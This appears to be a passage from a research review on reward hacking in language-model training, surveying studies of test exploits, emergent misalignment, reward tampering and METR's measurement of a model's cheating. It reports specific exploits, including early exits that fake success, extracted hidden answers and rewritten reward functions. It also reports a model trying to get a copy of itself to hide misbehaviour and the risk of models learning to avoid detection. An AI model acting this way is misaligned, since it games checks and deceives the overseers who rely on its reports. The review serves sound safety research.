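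Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly removing 30% or 50% of the reward criteria at each training step. With 50% removed, the fall on the scientific questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points. The theory of a perfect maximiser doesn't predict this improvement. If all criteria carry equal weight, the average reward over the random subsets equals the reward from the full rubric, so the best policy is the same. Removing criteria must therefore have changed which policy training reached. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removal adds noise to updates that depend heavily on a single criterion.

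Training can quickly make a model less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four, while its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether training causes such failures or leaves existing ones uncorrected. In cases where training had raised the reward, a correctness check found a higher share of exploits than in the data as a whole, which suggests that training was reinforcing them.

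More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in utility is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of utility across answers, K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the others. The best of n independent normal scores is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average.

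With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing the amount of data M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound on the gain by only 37%, from 3.77σ to 5.16σ. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

One experiment tested how peak utility depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as U and smaller ones as R. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak utility and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two were hard to tell apart. The √(log M) formula fitted significantly better for the larger reward models when the preferences contained no noise. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so it does not cover new behaviour that a model might discover during training.

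### Do more capable models exploit rewards more?

The experiments disagree with one another about capability. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between reward and utility. In the results of Yang and colleagues, larger models had smaller gaps:

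| Model size | Medical: peak score | Medical: late score | Medical: late gap | Science: peak score | Science: late score | Science: late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |

The scores come from the stronger judge, the gap is the difference between the two judges' scores, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. The largest model did best throughout, but its drop from peak to late score was about the same as the smallest model's (3.0 versus 3.5 points in medicine, and 17.1 versus 15.9 in science).

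Coding benchmarks show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how agents' programs score on tests the agents can see and on hidden tests. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but none had a gap of zero. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Anthropic's reasoning models exploited the tests less often as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher exploitation rates on ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* also raises the possibility that models still exploit tests as often, but on harder problems.

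The result probably differs from the traffic simulation because a complete, correct program passes both sets of tests. Honest work is then among the best policies for R, and a more capable model can earn the reward without an exploit. In the traffic simulation, blocking the merging cars earned more than any policy that let them through, so greater capability brought the agent closer to the bad optimum. A developer can't predict from κ alone whether greater capability will help, because that depends on which policy is best for R.

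### Rewarded exploits that teach a wider disposition

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit its coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The report, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that learning such exploits can give a model a broader tendency to misbehave.

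Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced Anthropic's set-up at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic told some models about the exploits in a prompt and trained others on synthetic documents describing them, such as fake news articles and research papers. It then trained both groups with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Anthropic reported that it could reduce the wider misbehaviour by preventing the exploits, by using more varied safety training, or by inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable.

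Golechha and colleagues trained open models, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on coding problems with three working exploits. One exploit ended the program early with an exit code that signals success. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt told them not to. When the exploits were described only in documents, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how often these models misbehaved afterwards.

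| Model and run | Average over all six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The wider misbehaviour was real but uneven. In the first run, one test contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the average. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than a control given the same training with the exploits disabled. The result for the smaller model was less clear because its control also drifted towards misbehaviour.

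The synthetic documents may also have caused some of the effect. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models misbehave more. When they accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than its control.

They didn't clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompting either. The model learned to exploit the tests in all six runs, each with different instructions, and the highest rates on the two tests in the table came from runs with inoculation prompts. With only one run per instruction, these differences could be chance.

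Other experiments suggest that exploits spread most easily to similar situations. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding environments that rewarded exploits. The model's exploit rate rose from 3% to 38% on an unfamiliar set of impossible coding tasks, but only slightly on two other sets. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used new ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

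Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model values beforehand would stop it from learning bad behaviour. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules, including to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the plain versions.

| | Harmful answers after 60 steps | Harmful answers after 120 steps |
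|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same as with rule training |
| Model with rule training | 60% | about the same as the original |
| Rule training, with some reward for following the rules | – | 65% |

The rule training slowed the change but did not prevent it. The rule-trained model reasoned that the rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, it argued that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The rule-trained models also learned to exploit coding tests, and automated monitors caught fewer of their exploits. But they still gamed simple written tasks less often than the original model, so the earlier training still had some effect.

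A disposition learned in training can extend to tampering with the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases, without having been trained to do so. Further training reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. According to the review, such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

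Evidence from ordinary training is harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. It calls the comparison suggestive but declines to infer a general effect of scale from such rates.

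Like the earlier case of o3-mini tampering with unit tests, these experiments involve large reward errors, so they provide little evidence about small ones. A model may learn a harmful disposition only when the exploit is plainly against its designer's wishes. Researchers could check this by rewarding an exploit that is almost as good as the intended behaviour, such as leaving the parcel on the step in dry weather, and then testing the model where that exploit does serious harm.

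### How much cheating changes a score

In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published an unusually direct comparison of score and intent (METR, 2026). It tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools.

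| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

If R counts every pass and U counts only passes within the rules, the error on a successful cheat is 1. The same runs then give a time horizon at least 24 times as long under R as under U. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

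The factor of 24 doesn't measure κ or even the average error. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. A 24-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings. If the success rate falls by 5 percentage points with each doubling of task length, counting the cheating as success has to raise the rate by only about 23 points to produce that increase, compared with about 46 points if the rate falls by 10 per doubling.

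Nor do the figures show why the model cheated. METR's tests were not the model's training reward, so the cheating may reflect a disposition from training, but METR says that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as success. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. But it warned that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may simply have learned to avoid detection.
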